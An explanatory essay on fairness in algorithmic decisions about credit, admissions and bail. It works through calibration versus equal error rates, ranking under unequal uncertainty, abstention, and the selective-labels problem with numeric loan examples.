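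A low score may also help to cause the default it predicts. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, compared consumers on either side of a 14-day limit that determines whether a further credit inquiry counts against them. One more counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. People with clean records did not default more as a result, but the default rate among people with earlier blemishes rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years. At least 13% of the relationship between score and default is self-fulfilling for people with blemishes. Measuring accuracy against later defaults therefore overstates the score's accuracy for this group, which is disproportionately made up of people from minority groups.

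Blattner and Nelson could assess only applicants who had a credit score. In the latest official count, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) estimated that one American adult in eight had no usable score in December 2020. Of all adults, 2.7% (7.0 million people) had no credit record, and 9.8% (about 25 million) had a record that was too sparse or too old to score.

These figures replace a widely quoted 2015 estimate that 26 million adults had no credit record in 2010. The corrected figure is 13.5 million, because the CFPB's earlier data had left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, debt collections or closed accounts. Many of these people moved into the unscored group, so the combined number of people with no record or no score changed less. The new estimates are not yet broken down by race. In the 2015 figures, about 15% of Black and Hispanic consumers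 and 9% of white consumers had no record. Those percentages are now known to be too high, but it is unknown how much of the difference between the groups remains after the correction.

### Ranking people for review

Many institutions use scores to decide whose application someone reads first. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) gives the example of a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. Of the 10,000 majority applicants, a model gives 1,000 a probability of 0.9 of being qualified and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01. The model has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them 0.1. The probabilities are calibrated, and the base rates are almost the same, 9.9% for the majority and 10% for the minority.

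Admissions staff who read files in order of how likely each applicant is to be qualified will fill the class after about 556 files, all from the majority group, even though they could expect to find 200 qualified applicants in the minority group. Reading files in proportion to the size of each group hardly helps. Staff would find about 11 of the 200 before the class was full, because they would be reading the strongest majority files alongside minority files chosen more or less at random.

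Rastogi and Joachims propose ranking applicants so that, at every point in the list, staff have reached the same fraction of each group's expected qualified applicants. The expected number in a group is the sum of its members' probabilities of being qualified, here 990 for the majority and 200 for the minority. The procedure sorts each group by probability, then repeatedly compares the next person from each group and adds the one who keeps the two fractions closest together. In the college example, it adds nearly two minority files for each majority file. When the class is full, staff will have found 42% of the qualified people in each group, about 416 and 84 students, but will have read about 1,300 files instead of 556.

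Rastogi and Joachims tested the rule on simulated data in which one group's probabilities were far less informative. The difference between the two fractions, added up over the whole list, was 1.1 under their rule, 15.4 when sorting by probability and 11.1 when representing groups in proportion to their size. Sorting by probability improves on a random order, and the rule kept 86% of that improvement, or nearly all of it when the difference in uncertainty was small. On US census data from Alabama and New York, with income above $50,000 in place of qualification, the rule kept the groups almost level when checked against people's actual incomes. Their audit of Amazon search results suggested that the site may favour its own brands, but they do not treat it as conclusive because they had to use their own model in place of Amazon's.

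The rule requires probabilities that are calibrated within each group, and it assumes that reviewers correctly judge the files they read. The second assumption makes the rule practical, because the college rejects unqualified applicants after reading their files, and the extra places on the list take only staff time. A bank that lent on the score alone would lose money when borrowers defaulted.

### Declining to predict

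Another response to uncertainty is to withhold the prediction and pass the case to a person, which computer scientists call abstention or selective classification. If the bank in the loan example sent everyone with a score between 0.4 and 0.8 to a loan officer, it would send all 1,000 members of group T and nobody from group H. Several recent papers warn of this pattern. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) explains that models are less confident about small groups because they have less data on them, so a confidence threshold withholds predictions most often for the smallest subgroups. It proposes withholding a prediction only when the evidence is strong enough to rule out giving everyone in a subgroup the same answer, whichever answer that is. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could also cite uncertainty as an excuse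 to avoid people it would rather not serve.

Withholding uncertain predictions does not make the remaining ones fair. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports an experiment on predicting income in which a model withheld its most uncertain predictions. False negative rates still differed by up to 40 percentage points, with the widest gap between white men and Black women. When the model also withheld predictions at high risk of being unfair, the largest gap fell to 20 points.

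A confidence threshold would not help the minority applicants in the college example either. The usual measures count a probability as uncertain when it is near 0.5, so they treat a score of 0.1 as being just as certain as a score of 0.9. The college would classify all 2,000 minority applicants as reasonably safe rejections, even though the model gives them that low score because it has so little information about them.

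Whether referral hurts an applicant depends on the alternative. Members of group T would otherwise be refused automatically, so a loan officer who could ask for payslips or rent records might be their best chance. But Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that the officer doesn't know the future outcome either, and that referred applicants wait longer and depend on the judgment of the officer they get. They argue that under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral threshold that refers more people from a protected group could be indirect discrimination, unless the lender can show that the threshold is a proportionate way to reduce mistakes.

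Sargeant and colleagues prefer that the officer see every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. This keeps all applicants in the same process and gives the officer more information. They prefer it on legal grounds, because they are unsure whether warnings improve decisions. An officer who reads the warning as a mark against the applicant may refuse someone the model recommended with low confidence.

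## Whether unequal error rates are unfair

A lender cannot eliminate uncertainty. In the loan example, the bank's acceptances and refusals are equally reliable for both groups, so by that measure it judges them equally well. But it refuses 44% of the qualified people in group L and only 18% of those in group H, which by another measure puts group L at a serious disadvantage.

The same disagreement became a public controversy in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that built the tool, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of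 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both claims. The positive outcome here is reoffending, so a false positive is a person rated high-risk who would not reoffend. In the loan example, the equivalent is a qualified applicant whom the bank refuses.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's explanation is a piece of arithmetic. In a group of N applicants with base rate p, the bank accepts N × p × TPR qualified people, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each of them it also accepts (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, where PPV is the positive predictive value. At a PPV of 90%, that is one unqualified person for every nine qualified ones. Dividing the accepted unqualified people by all N × (1 − p) unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate:

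FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The figures in the loan table satisfy the formula. For group H, 0.66/0.34 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.818 = 0.176. For group L, 0.48/0.52 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.5625 = 0.058.

If 90% of accepted people repay in both groups (a PPV of 90%), the false positive rate is 0.216 times the true positive rate in group H and 0.103 times in group L. If the bank could accept 81.8% of qualified people in both groups at this PPV, it would accept 17.6% of unqualified people in group H and 8.4% in group L. When the PPVs are equal, both error rates can match only if the base rates are equal, no accepted borrower defaults, or the bank accepts no qualified people.

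The formula alone doesn't determine which group has the lower true positive rate, but adding the negative predictive value does. In both groups, 90% of accepted people repay and 30% of refused people would have repaid, so a group's base rate p is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.3. The bank must therefore accept a share (p − 0.3)/0.6 of each group, which is 60% of group H and 30% of group L. The true positive rate is 1.5 × (1 − 0.3/p), which rises with the base rate. When both predictive values are equal across groups, the group with the lower base rate has a larger share of its qualified members refused. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so error rates had to differ at any cutoff where a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

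Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about scores, with no cutoff involved, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score of qualified people is the same in both groups, and the average score of unqualified people is the same in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

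This is because a calibrated score's average over a whole group equals the group's base rate p. If y is the average score of qualified people and x is the average score of unqualified people, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be too. The only exception is a perfect score, with x = 0 and y = 1, which makes the left-hand fraction undefined. The bank's score is calibrated, but x and y are both higher in group H.

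Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to human judgement as well as algorithms. A score that almost meets the three conditions must predict almost perfectly or apply to groups with almost equal base rates. Equal base rates guarantee only that some score meets the conditions, such as one that gives everybody the base rate. Groups H and T have the same base rate, but the bank's calibrated score still leads it to accept nobody from group T.

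### When calibration and equal error rates can coexist

Decisions from a calibrated score can have equal error rates, as Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) showed in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, although many people took these results to mean that they never can. Calibration is a property of the scores, while equal error rates can be required of the decisions that a cutoff produces from them. If a calibrated score has many values, accepted people in group H might repay 94% of the time and accepted people in group L 88% of the time. The predictive values then differ, so Chouldechova's formula no longer rules out equal error rates.

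Reich and Vijaykumar show that a set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with a given cutoff if and only if, in each group, the share of accepted people who would repay is at least the cutoff and the share of refused people who would have repaid is below it. Such a score can give equal error rates if both groups can achieve the same pair of true and false positive rates and that pair meets the condition in each group. More informative data make more pairs achievable.

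The loan example fails the test. In group H, the best ratio of true to false positive rates the bank can reach is 81.8 to 17.6, or about 4.6. At that ratio, only 81% of the people accepted in group L would repay, which is below the 86% cutoff, so a profit-seeking bank would refuse them. The bank could equalise only the true positive rates, but the cheapest way would be to accept the same 300 people in group L as before and turn away, at random, 188 of the 600 strongest applicants in group H, so nobody in group L would gain.

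Richer data can give a better result. Reich and Vijaykumar used a US household survey to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. They assumed a lender would accept people who scored above about 0.9, and compared people with and without education beyond secondary school.

| Score | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more / less educated | False positive rate, more / less educated |
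|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all data | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% |
| Calibrated, equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% |
| Most accurate, sensitive data left out | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% |

Equalizing true positive rates raises the lender's loss by 3%. Leaving out sensitive data, a common practice, raises it by 14% and makes it harder for qualified people in both groups to get a loan. Reich and Vijaykumar also adjusted the COMPAS scores so that Black and white defendants had equal error rates while the scores stayed calibrated.

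The adjustment gives some people a less accurate score than the data allow, partly at random. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied the harder problem of equalising errors in the scores themselves. They found that a calibrated score can equalise only one kind of error, and that no method for doing so does better than randomising a share of an existing model's predictions. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* calls this "an intuitively disturbing procedure." A person in group H whom the bank refuses in order to balance error rates could fairly object that they did nothing to deserve it.

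### Equal chances for the equally qualified

People who defend equal error rates think first of the person who would have repaid a loan. Kleinberg and colleagues explain the appeal with risk scores. If people who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, those in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores." Hertweck and Heitz add that this reasoning holds only if the outcome is the moral reason for the benefit and is recorded without bias. If bank staff allow men more time than women before recording a late payment, the repayment data already favour men, and equal error rates measured with those data would preserve that advantage.

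Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal penalties. Suppose courts impose one penalty on everyone rated high-risk and a lighter one on everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between two groups' average penalties then equals the gap between their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points and the sentences by one year, those in the group with the higher rate would serve an average of 73 more days.

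Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, also make a practical argument. Requiring equal error rates shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the lender, which then has a reason to improve them. To accept 82% of the qualified people in group L, the bank in the loan example would have to lend to about 409 people who score 0.3, of whom 286 would default. Since a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns, the bank would lose almost six times its entire profit from both groups. That would give it a strong reason to get better data. But if the rule requires only equality, the bank could meet it far more cheaply by turning away strong applicants from group H.

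Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, tested whether unequal error rates indicate poor data. On the Broward County records, their model predicted violent reoffending about as well for Black defendants as for white defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but the false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants. They then worsened the predictions for Black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. Equal error rates are therefore not a reliable sign of good prediction, although perfect predictions would make the error rates zero for both groups.

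In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a more modest case for error rates. She argues that equal predictive values concern what a decision-maker should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the decision-maker does. Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in itself.

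In the loan example, the bank uses one cutoff for everybody, yet the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 0.97 in group H and 0.13 in group L. Someone who saw only these ratios might wrongly suspect that the bank applies a stricter cutoff to group L, but they would have a good reason to ask the bank what its cutoffs are.

### Coins in two rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines that each person receives a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes to room A or room B, again at random. An algorithm reports the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. There is no fairer or more accurate way to predict the toss.

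| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails coins predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads coins predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

Hedden lists eleven statistical measures of fairness. The predictions in the coin example satisfy only one of them, calibration. They violate the other ten, including equal error rates and equal predictive values, even though half the coins land heads in both rooms. These rates differ because Room B has more borderline cases, with labels near 0.5. If a perfectly fair procedure can violate a measure, fairness does not require that measure.

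Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about real decisions under the name infra-marginality. In their view, a lender or a court acts fairly if it holds everyone to the same cutoff on an accurate estimate of risk. A false positive rate is an average over everyone who would not reoffend, including people far below the cutoff, so it also depends on how risk is spread within each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start to enforce minor drug laws mainly against Black people. The new defendants are at low risk of violence, so courts release them before trial. This lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants, because it adds people who would not reoffend without adding to the number detained, even though the community is worse off.

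Equalising error rates has drawbacks too. Police in Broward County rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. When risks differ this much, the most efficient way to equalise false positive rates is to use a different cutoff for each group. Courts would then detain some members of one group whose risk doesn't justify detention, and release some members of the other whose risk does. Victims of violence mostly know their attackers, so the additional crimes would mostly harm the community the rule was meant to help. This reasoning depends on accurate data, and Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that arrest records can overstate Black defendants' risk, especially for minor offences.

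Robert Long (2020) applies similar reasoning to false positive rates in *Fairness in machine learning*. He argues that a cutoff reflects how a decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other, and that a single cutoff applies the same weighting to everyone. Nobody has a reason to wish they were in the group with the better error rate, because an applicant from group L who moved to group H with the same file would get the same score and the same answer. Long allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly, and Hedden allows that a gap may be evidence of a fault elsewhere, such as predictions that rely on group membership.

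Long's argument compares applicants with the same file. Among people who would repay, however, those in group H are much more likely to get a loan. Much of the dispute is over which comparison matters. The bank can see only the file, and it is hard to blame a lender for failing to act on something it could not know. But the file matters to the bank only as evidence of whether the person will repay, and that evidence serves qualified people in group H better. A procedure that is fair in Long's sense can therefore leave one group's qualified members with worse prospects. Long's argument shows that the bank has not singled them out, but somebody may still have a duty to improve their prospects.

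### People and coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply to Hedden that a coin's label and a credit score are different kinds of probability. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times. A model instead estimates the defendant's risk from what similar people did, which is like tossing a thousand coins once each and assuming that they all have the same bias.

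They give the example of a car insurer that could base a customer's premium either only on the customer's own driving record or on the accidents of other people of the same age and gender. If the insurer used other people's accidents, the customer could object to paying for their driving. Viganò and colleagues trace this objection to a principle that many philosophers defend, that people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Stronger claims can override this one. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about patients of a certain race if doing so makes the patient more likely to survive.

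On this view, a prediction from other people's data always needs a justification, usually its overall benefit. Viganò and colleagues argue that this benefit may not be enough unless the harm from wrong predictions also falls proportionately on each group, and equal error rates might ensure this. They don't claim to know which measure makes the harm proportionate, but they conclude that Hedden's coins give no reason to rule out any measure.

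Hedden's argument does not require predictions to come from a person's own history. Hedden imagines an algorithm that predicts loan defaults from any data, and then sends the borrowers to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, yet the algorithm is not unfair to anyone for being in room B. The claim that people should be treated as individuals also fits poorly with group measures. If it is wrong to judge people by the records of others, the bank wrongs everyone it scores, including the people it accepts, and equalising the error rates would not make any of these judgements more individual.

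Hedden grants that race and gender, unlike the random rooms, have been the basis of oppression and influence both how people behave and the data about them. This difference gives a reason to care about error gaps between some groups and not others. But because that reason comes from the groups' history, it does not make equal error rates a general condition of fairness.

### Whether calibration is enough, or necessary

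The coin example cannot violate calibration, but this alone does not show that fairness requires calibration. Hedden's reason for requiring it is that a score should be equally good evidence about members of each group. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of repayment for one group and 50% for another, a lender that knew this would have a reason to treat people with equal scores differently.

A bank can still discriminate with a calibrated score. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and bases its scores only on postal area, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white people in the same area default equally often, the score is calibrated, and the bank can refuse creditworthy people who live in areas with many defaults. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. The bank in the loan example could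 similarly give everyone in group L the group average of 0.48. The score would be calibrated within each group, but the bank would refuse all 1,000 people in group L, including the 300 whose files justify a 0.9. Fairness therefore also requires the bank to make reasonable use of what it knows.

Other philosophers doubt that fairness requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that nobody considers a lack of calibration unfair in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* makes a similar argument, but only about calibration failures caused by different base rates. The employer in Reich's model who requires a test result of 2 from everyone illustrates this. Among people who score exactly 2, average ability is 1 in group H and 0.5 in group L, so the same result means something different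 in each group. Yet requiring the same result from everyone looks like a clear case of fair treatment.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, conclude that calibration and equal error rates each matter for fairness in some cases and not in others. An example that supports a measure in one setting is therefore weak evidence for using it in another. This seems right for lending and hiring, because places awarded by a competitive test are supposed to be awarded for the result itself, while a credit score is useful only if it indicates how likely repayment is.

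### Equal acceptance rates and past injustice

The arguments so far take the difference between the base rates as given. If injustice caused that difference, one might want equal acceptance rates instead. Hertweck and Heitz set two conditions for this. The groups' data must differ because of unjust circumstances, which would lead to unjust differences in decisions if nobody intervened. The intervention must also not harm the group that is already worse off.

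Hedden objects that equal acceptance rates would condemn even an algorithm that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly. The objection has less force against someone who wants to correct the base rates, because even perfect predictions would carry the effects of injustice into the decisions. The condition about harm is harder to meet. To accept 600 people from group L, the bank would have to lend to 300 more people who score 0.3. Of these, 90 would repay and 210 would default and face fees, penalties and damaged credit records. A college place or a job carries less of this risk, and Chouldechova likewise considers equal rates suitable for admissions and employment but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

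The looser rule compares only people with, for example, similar credit histories. Hertweck and Heitz point out that it relies on those histories being unbiased. If staff record women's late payments more strictly than men's, women with the same record as men are better borrowers and should be accepted more often, but the rule would prevent that.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that the measures conflict because researchers study a single decision in isolation. Green proposes also examining the social conditions that make the groups different and whether the decision has to be so consequential. For the bank, this could mean asking why group L has less savings and whether a refusal has to leave someone without any affordable credit. The arithmetic stays the same, but the bank can consider responses other than adjusting the error rates.

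### A disadvantage that nobody intended

Some accounts of discrimination count it as wrong only if it is intentional. Hertweck and Heitz think these accounts fit automated decisions poorly because software has no intentions. They turn instead to egalitarianism, the idea that people should be treated equally and that some goods should be shared equally. Egalitarians disagree about which inequalities are fair. Luck egalitarians object to those that come from brute luck, such as the wealth of one's parents. If group L's lower base rate comes from inherited poverty, luck egalitarians object to the resulting gap whether or not anyone at the bank meant harm.

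American law has also looked beyond intention. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how the Duke Power Company began in 1955 to require a high school diploma for promotion, which kept out most Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that the rule was illegal, whatever the company's motive, because it had little to do with job performance. An employer could defend a rule that was necessary for the work. By analogy, a bank could defend a difference in refusal rates between groups if it resulted from accurate predictions of repayment.

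Philosophers disagree about whether harm of this kind is discrimination. Hedden cites Benjamin Eidelson's view that laws against it are best seen as programmes to widen opportunity. Hedden also suggests that any unfairness may be to the group rather than to its individual members. The loan example supports this suggestion. A qualified person in group L with a score of 0.3 gets no loan, but neither do 120 qualified people in group H with the same score, under the same rule. This happens more often in group L, to 210 of its 480 qualified members, compared with 120 of 660 in group H.

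An individual has a stronger complaint if the bank could easily have learned more. The best available prediction depends partly on which data the bank chose to collect. If it could have identified most of the 210 by checking their rent payments but skipped the check to save a little money, its saving left them worse off. When no such check exists, it is hard to find anything the bank owed a particular applicant and failed to provide.

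Somebody still has to bear the losses caused by uncertainty. At present the bank loses money on 90 defaults, and 330 qualified people go without a loan. If it accepted everyone in group L, it would lend to the group's remaining 210 qualified people, but 490 more borrowers would default. Because a default costs the bank six times what a repaid loan earns, its net loss for each additional qualified borrower would equal the earnings from 13 repaid loans. The bank could shift some of this loss to other borrowers by raising interest rates, or a government could shift it to taxpayers by guaranteeing the loans.

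Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias presuppose an answer to this question that favours the decision-maker. If bias means a departure from profit maximisation, a bank that maximises its profit is unbiased by definition, however its refusals affect group L. Kasy would study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. That would count the refused applicants' losses, though it would not determine how much weight to give them against the bank's.

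The case for making the bank pay is strongest when the bank can reduce the uncertainty, as Hardt and colleagues hoped it would. It is weaker when the cost comes from poverty that the bank did not cause and the bank cannot reduce the uncertainty. Hedden compares the situation to charging drivers to enter a crowded city, which reduces traffic but hurts poorer commuters. The better policy is to keep the charge and cut those commuters' taxes, because the charge need not solve both problems. But Hedden accepts that governments often will not enact measures like the tax cut, and thinks that in at least some of those cases there is good reason to change or abandon an algorithm even though its predictions are fair.

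## Outcomes recorded only for the people accepted

The dispute over error rates assumes that somebody can calculate them. In the loan example, an all-seeing observer could, because they knew which refused applicants would have repaid. The bank has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted.

| | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted and repaid | 540 | 270 |
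| Accepted and defaulted | 60 | 30 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 400 | 700 |

The bank can still calculate its acceptance rates and positive predictive values from these records, but not its negative predictive values, true positive rates or false positive rates. It knows the numerator of group L's true positive rate, the 270 qualified people who got loans, but not the denominator, the number of qualified people who applied. If all 700 refused applicants in group L would have repaid, the true positive rate would be 270/970, or 28%. If none of them would have, it would be 100%.

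### Equal by construction

If an analyst checks fairness using only the 900 known outcomes and leaves out the 1,100 missing ones, the acceptance rate will be 100% for both qualified and unqualified people in every group, because everyone with a known outcome got a loan.

| | Borrowers only, H / L | All applicants, H / L |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are qualified | 90% / 90% | 66% / 48% |
| True positive rate | 100% / 100% | 81.8% / 56.3% |
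| False positive rate | 100% / 100% | 17.6% / 5.8% |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 90% / 90% | 82% / 76% |

The two groups look identical in the borrowers' file. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, among accepted people, the gap in true positive rates is zero under any policy, even one that refuses nearly all of group L. The gaps in the other two measures they study, the share who are qualified and the share of correct decisions, can be zero among accepted people but large among everyone. They also warn that software a lender trains to shrink the gap among accepted people can learn to choose borrowers who make the groups look alike, without changing the gap among everyone.

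### Bail, credit and college

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) is the usual reference for this problem and uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. Judges may also act on information missing from the file, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom.

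Their method, contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. The analyst takes the defendants whom a lenient judge released and lets a model choose some of them to detain, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst then compares the remaining defendants' rate of failure to appear with that of the defendants the stricter judge released. All the outcomes are known because the lenient judge released everyone the model chose from. The comparison is sound only if the two judges see similar defendants. It also covers only overall failure rates, so the groups' error rates remain unknown. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues took the same approach to New York City bail cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, still describes the core problem as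 evaluating a new system with data that the old one produced.

Selective labels also affect the COMPAS dispute. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, point out that ProPublica's data leave out defendants who remained in jail. ProPublica's reported false positive rates therefore describe only people who were released.

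Lenders faced this problem well before it had this name. One response, which credit scorers call the "known good-bad" approach, is to build and test a model only on past borrowers whose loans are known to have gone well or badly. The alternative, reject inference, also includes refused applicants, often by assigning each a predicted outcome.

Most applicants a college rejects study elsewhere, but their grades there come from different courses and examiners, so those grades do not fill the gap in the college's records. Police records have a similar gap because the police can record only the offences they detect.

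### Why the outcome is missing

What an analyst can do about a missing outcome depends on why it is missing. Outcomes are missing at random if, among people with the same recorded data, the accepted and the refused would have the same outcomes on average:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a, D = 0).

The name is misleading, because the decisions need not be random. They can follow strict rules, as long as those rules use only the recorded data and anything else that affects the decision is unrelated to repayment.

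Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, and 50 of them would repay. The bank has money for 50 loans and gives them to the first 50 to apply. If the order of applying is unrelated to repayment, about 25 of the borrowers will repay, and about 25 of the people refused would have repaid. The refused applicants' outcomes are missing at random, so the bank can correctly infer from its borrowers that about half of all people with this file repay.

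Now suppose a loan officer interviews all 100 applicants, writes nothing down, and picks 50. The officer is a good judge of people, and 35 of the 50 repay, while only 15 of the 50 refused would have. The records now show a 70% repayment rate for applicants with this file, although the true rate is 50% overall and 30% among those refused. A model trained on these records would predict a 70% chance of repayment for the next applicant with the same file, which would be too high if nobody interviewed that applicant.

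Applicants also affect which outcomes a bank observes. Kallus and Zhou (2018) note in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a borrower may take a different offer, and that people with good credit probably have more offers. If, among applicants with the same file, those most likely to repay go to a cheaper lender, the bank's records understate how often applicants with that file repay.

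Colleges probably select applicants partly on qualities that test scores do not measure. A selective college rarely admits someone with a low score unless the rest of the application is unusually strong, so its students with an SAT score of 1200 are probably better prepared than most applicants with that score. The difference in grades that Friedman and colleagues found between students with 1600 and students with 1200 may therefore understate the difference that the colleges would see if they admitted everyone. Friedman and colleagues also found that disadvantaged students did no better than classmates with similar scores, but that result too covers only the students whom the colleges admitted.

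A bank's data can't settle whether outcomes are missing at random, because the assumption is about outcomes the bank doesn't have. To judge it, an analyst has to know how the decisions were made. The assumption is more plausible when an automated system follows its score than when an officer interviews applicants.

Even when outcomes are missing at random, the records of accepted people may not show how the refused would have fared. In the loan example, the bank decides by the score alone, so outcomes are missing at random, but everyone it accepted scored 0.9. Its 900 repayment records include nobody who scored 0.3, so the bank could not have learned from them that three in ten such people would repay. An analyst also needs positivity, which means that people with every kind of file have some chance of acceptance. Standard corrections give more weight to the few accepted people who resemble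 the refused, so they cannot work for a kind of file that the bank always refuses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) proposes that a model learn from the consistent decisions of human experts where there is reason to believe that the consistency comes from expertise.

### Fair on the records, unfair to the applicants

Suppose both conditions hold, so that a lender can learn the right probability of repayment for every kind of file. Kallus and Zhou showed that an attempt to make the lender's decisions fair can still fail. They examined the method of Hardt and colleagues, which sets a separate cutoff for each group so that the true positive rates are equal. The lender can calculate those rates only from its past borrowers.

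Suppose the bank in the loan example builds a new model from richer data and sets a cutoff for each group so that the model accepts 90% of past borrowers who repaid, which is 486 of 540 in group H and 243 of 270 in group L. Qualified people whom the bank refused tend to have weaker files, so suppose the new model would accept one in five of them, or 24 of 120 in group H and 42 of 210 in group L.

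| | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers who repaid, accepted by the new model | 486 of 540 (90%) | 243 of 270 (90%) |
| Refused people who would have repaid, accepted by the new model | 24 of 120 (20%) | 42 of 210 (20%) |
| All qualified people, accepted by the new model | 510 of 660 (77%) | 285 of 480 (59%) |

The true positive rates are 77% for group H and 59% for group L, although the bank believes it has equalised them at 90%. The new model performs worse among the people refused than among past borrowers, but in each case it performs equally well for both groups. The 18-point gap appears because the old system refused 18% of the qualified people in group H and 44% of those in group L, and the adjustment left them out.

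Kallus and Zhou call such a gap residual unfairness and give an exact expression for it. For each group, let Δ be the false negative rate among past borrowers minus the false negative rate among all applicants. When a lender has equalised false negative rates among past borrowers, the remaining gap in true positive rates among all applicants is Δ for one group minus Δ for the other. Δ is 10% − 22.7% = −12.7 points for group H and 10% − 40.6% = −30.6 points for group L, so the gap is 17.9 points in favour of group H.

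The two values differ when the old decisions were more lenient toward one group. If a lender went further down its list of creditworthy applicants in group H than in group L, its borrowers from H resemble the rest of their group, while its borrowers from L are much stronger than the rest of theirs. Kallus and Zhou prove a strong and a weak version of this result. In the strong version, qualified people in the favoured group's records have lower scores than qualified people in that group generally, while in the other group they have higher scores. Then no cutoffs chosen by the method of Hardt and colleagues can favour the second group, and some will put it at a disadvantage. Lenders seldom meet this condition, because they prefer high scores in every group. The weak version covers the ordinary case, in which qualified people in both groups' records have higher scores than qualified people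 in those groups generally, but the gap is much larger for one group. If that holds throughout some range of scores, every pair of equalising cutoffs within the range disadvantages the group that the old decisions treated more harshly.

The adjustment does work if the old decisions depended only on group membership. If a lender had tossed a coin for each member of group L and refused those who lost, it would have been grossly unfair, but the members it accepted would still be a representative sample of the group. The problem arises when decisions also depend on the applicant's file, as they normally do in lending.

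Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, giving one group fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. Approval depended on the same data as repayment, so repayment outcomes were missing at random by design. For every cutoff the lender used for the better-off group, the matching cutoff for the disadvantaged group was higher when derived from approved loans than when derived from all applicants. Any adjusted model that seemed to accept the same share of qualified people in both groups, between 58% and 95%, actually accepted a smaller share of those in the disadvantaged group.

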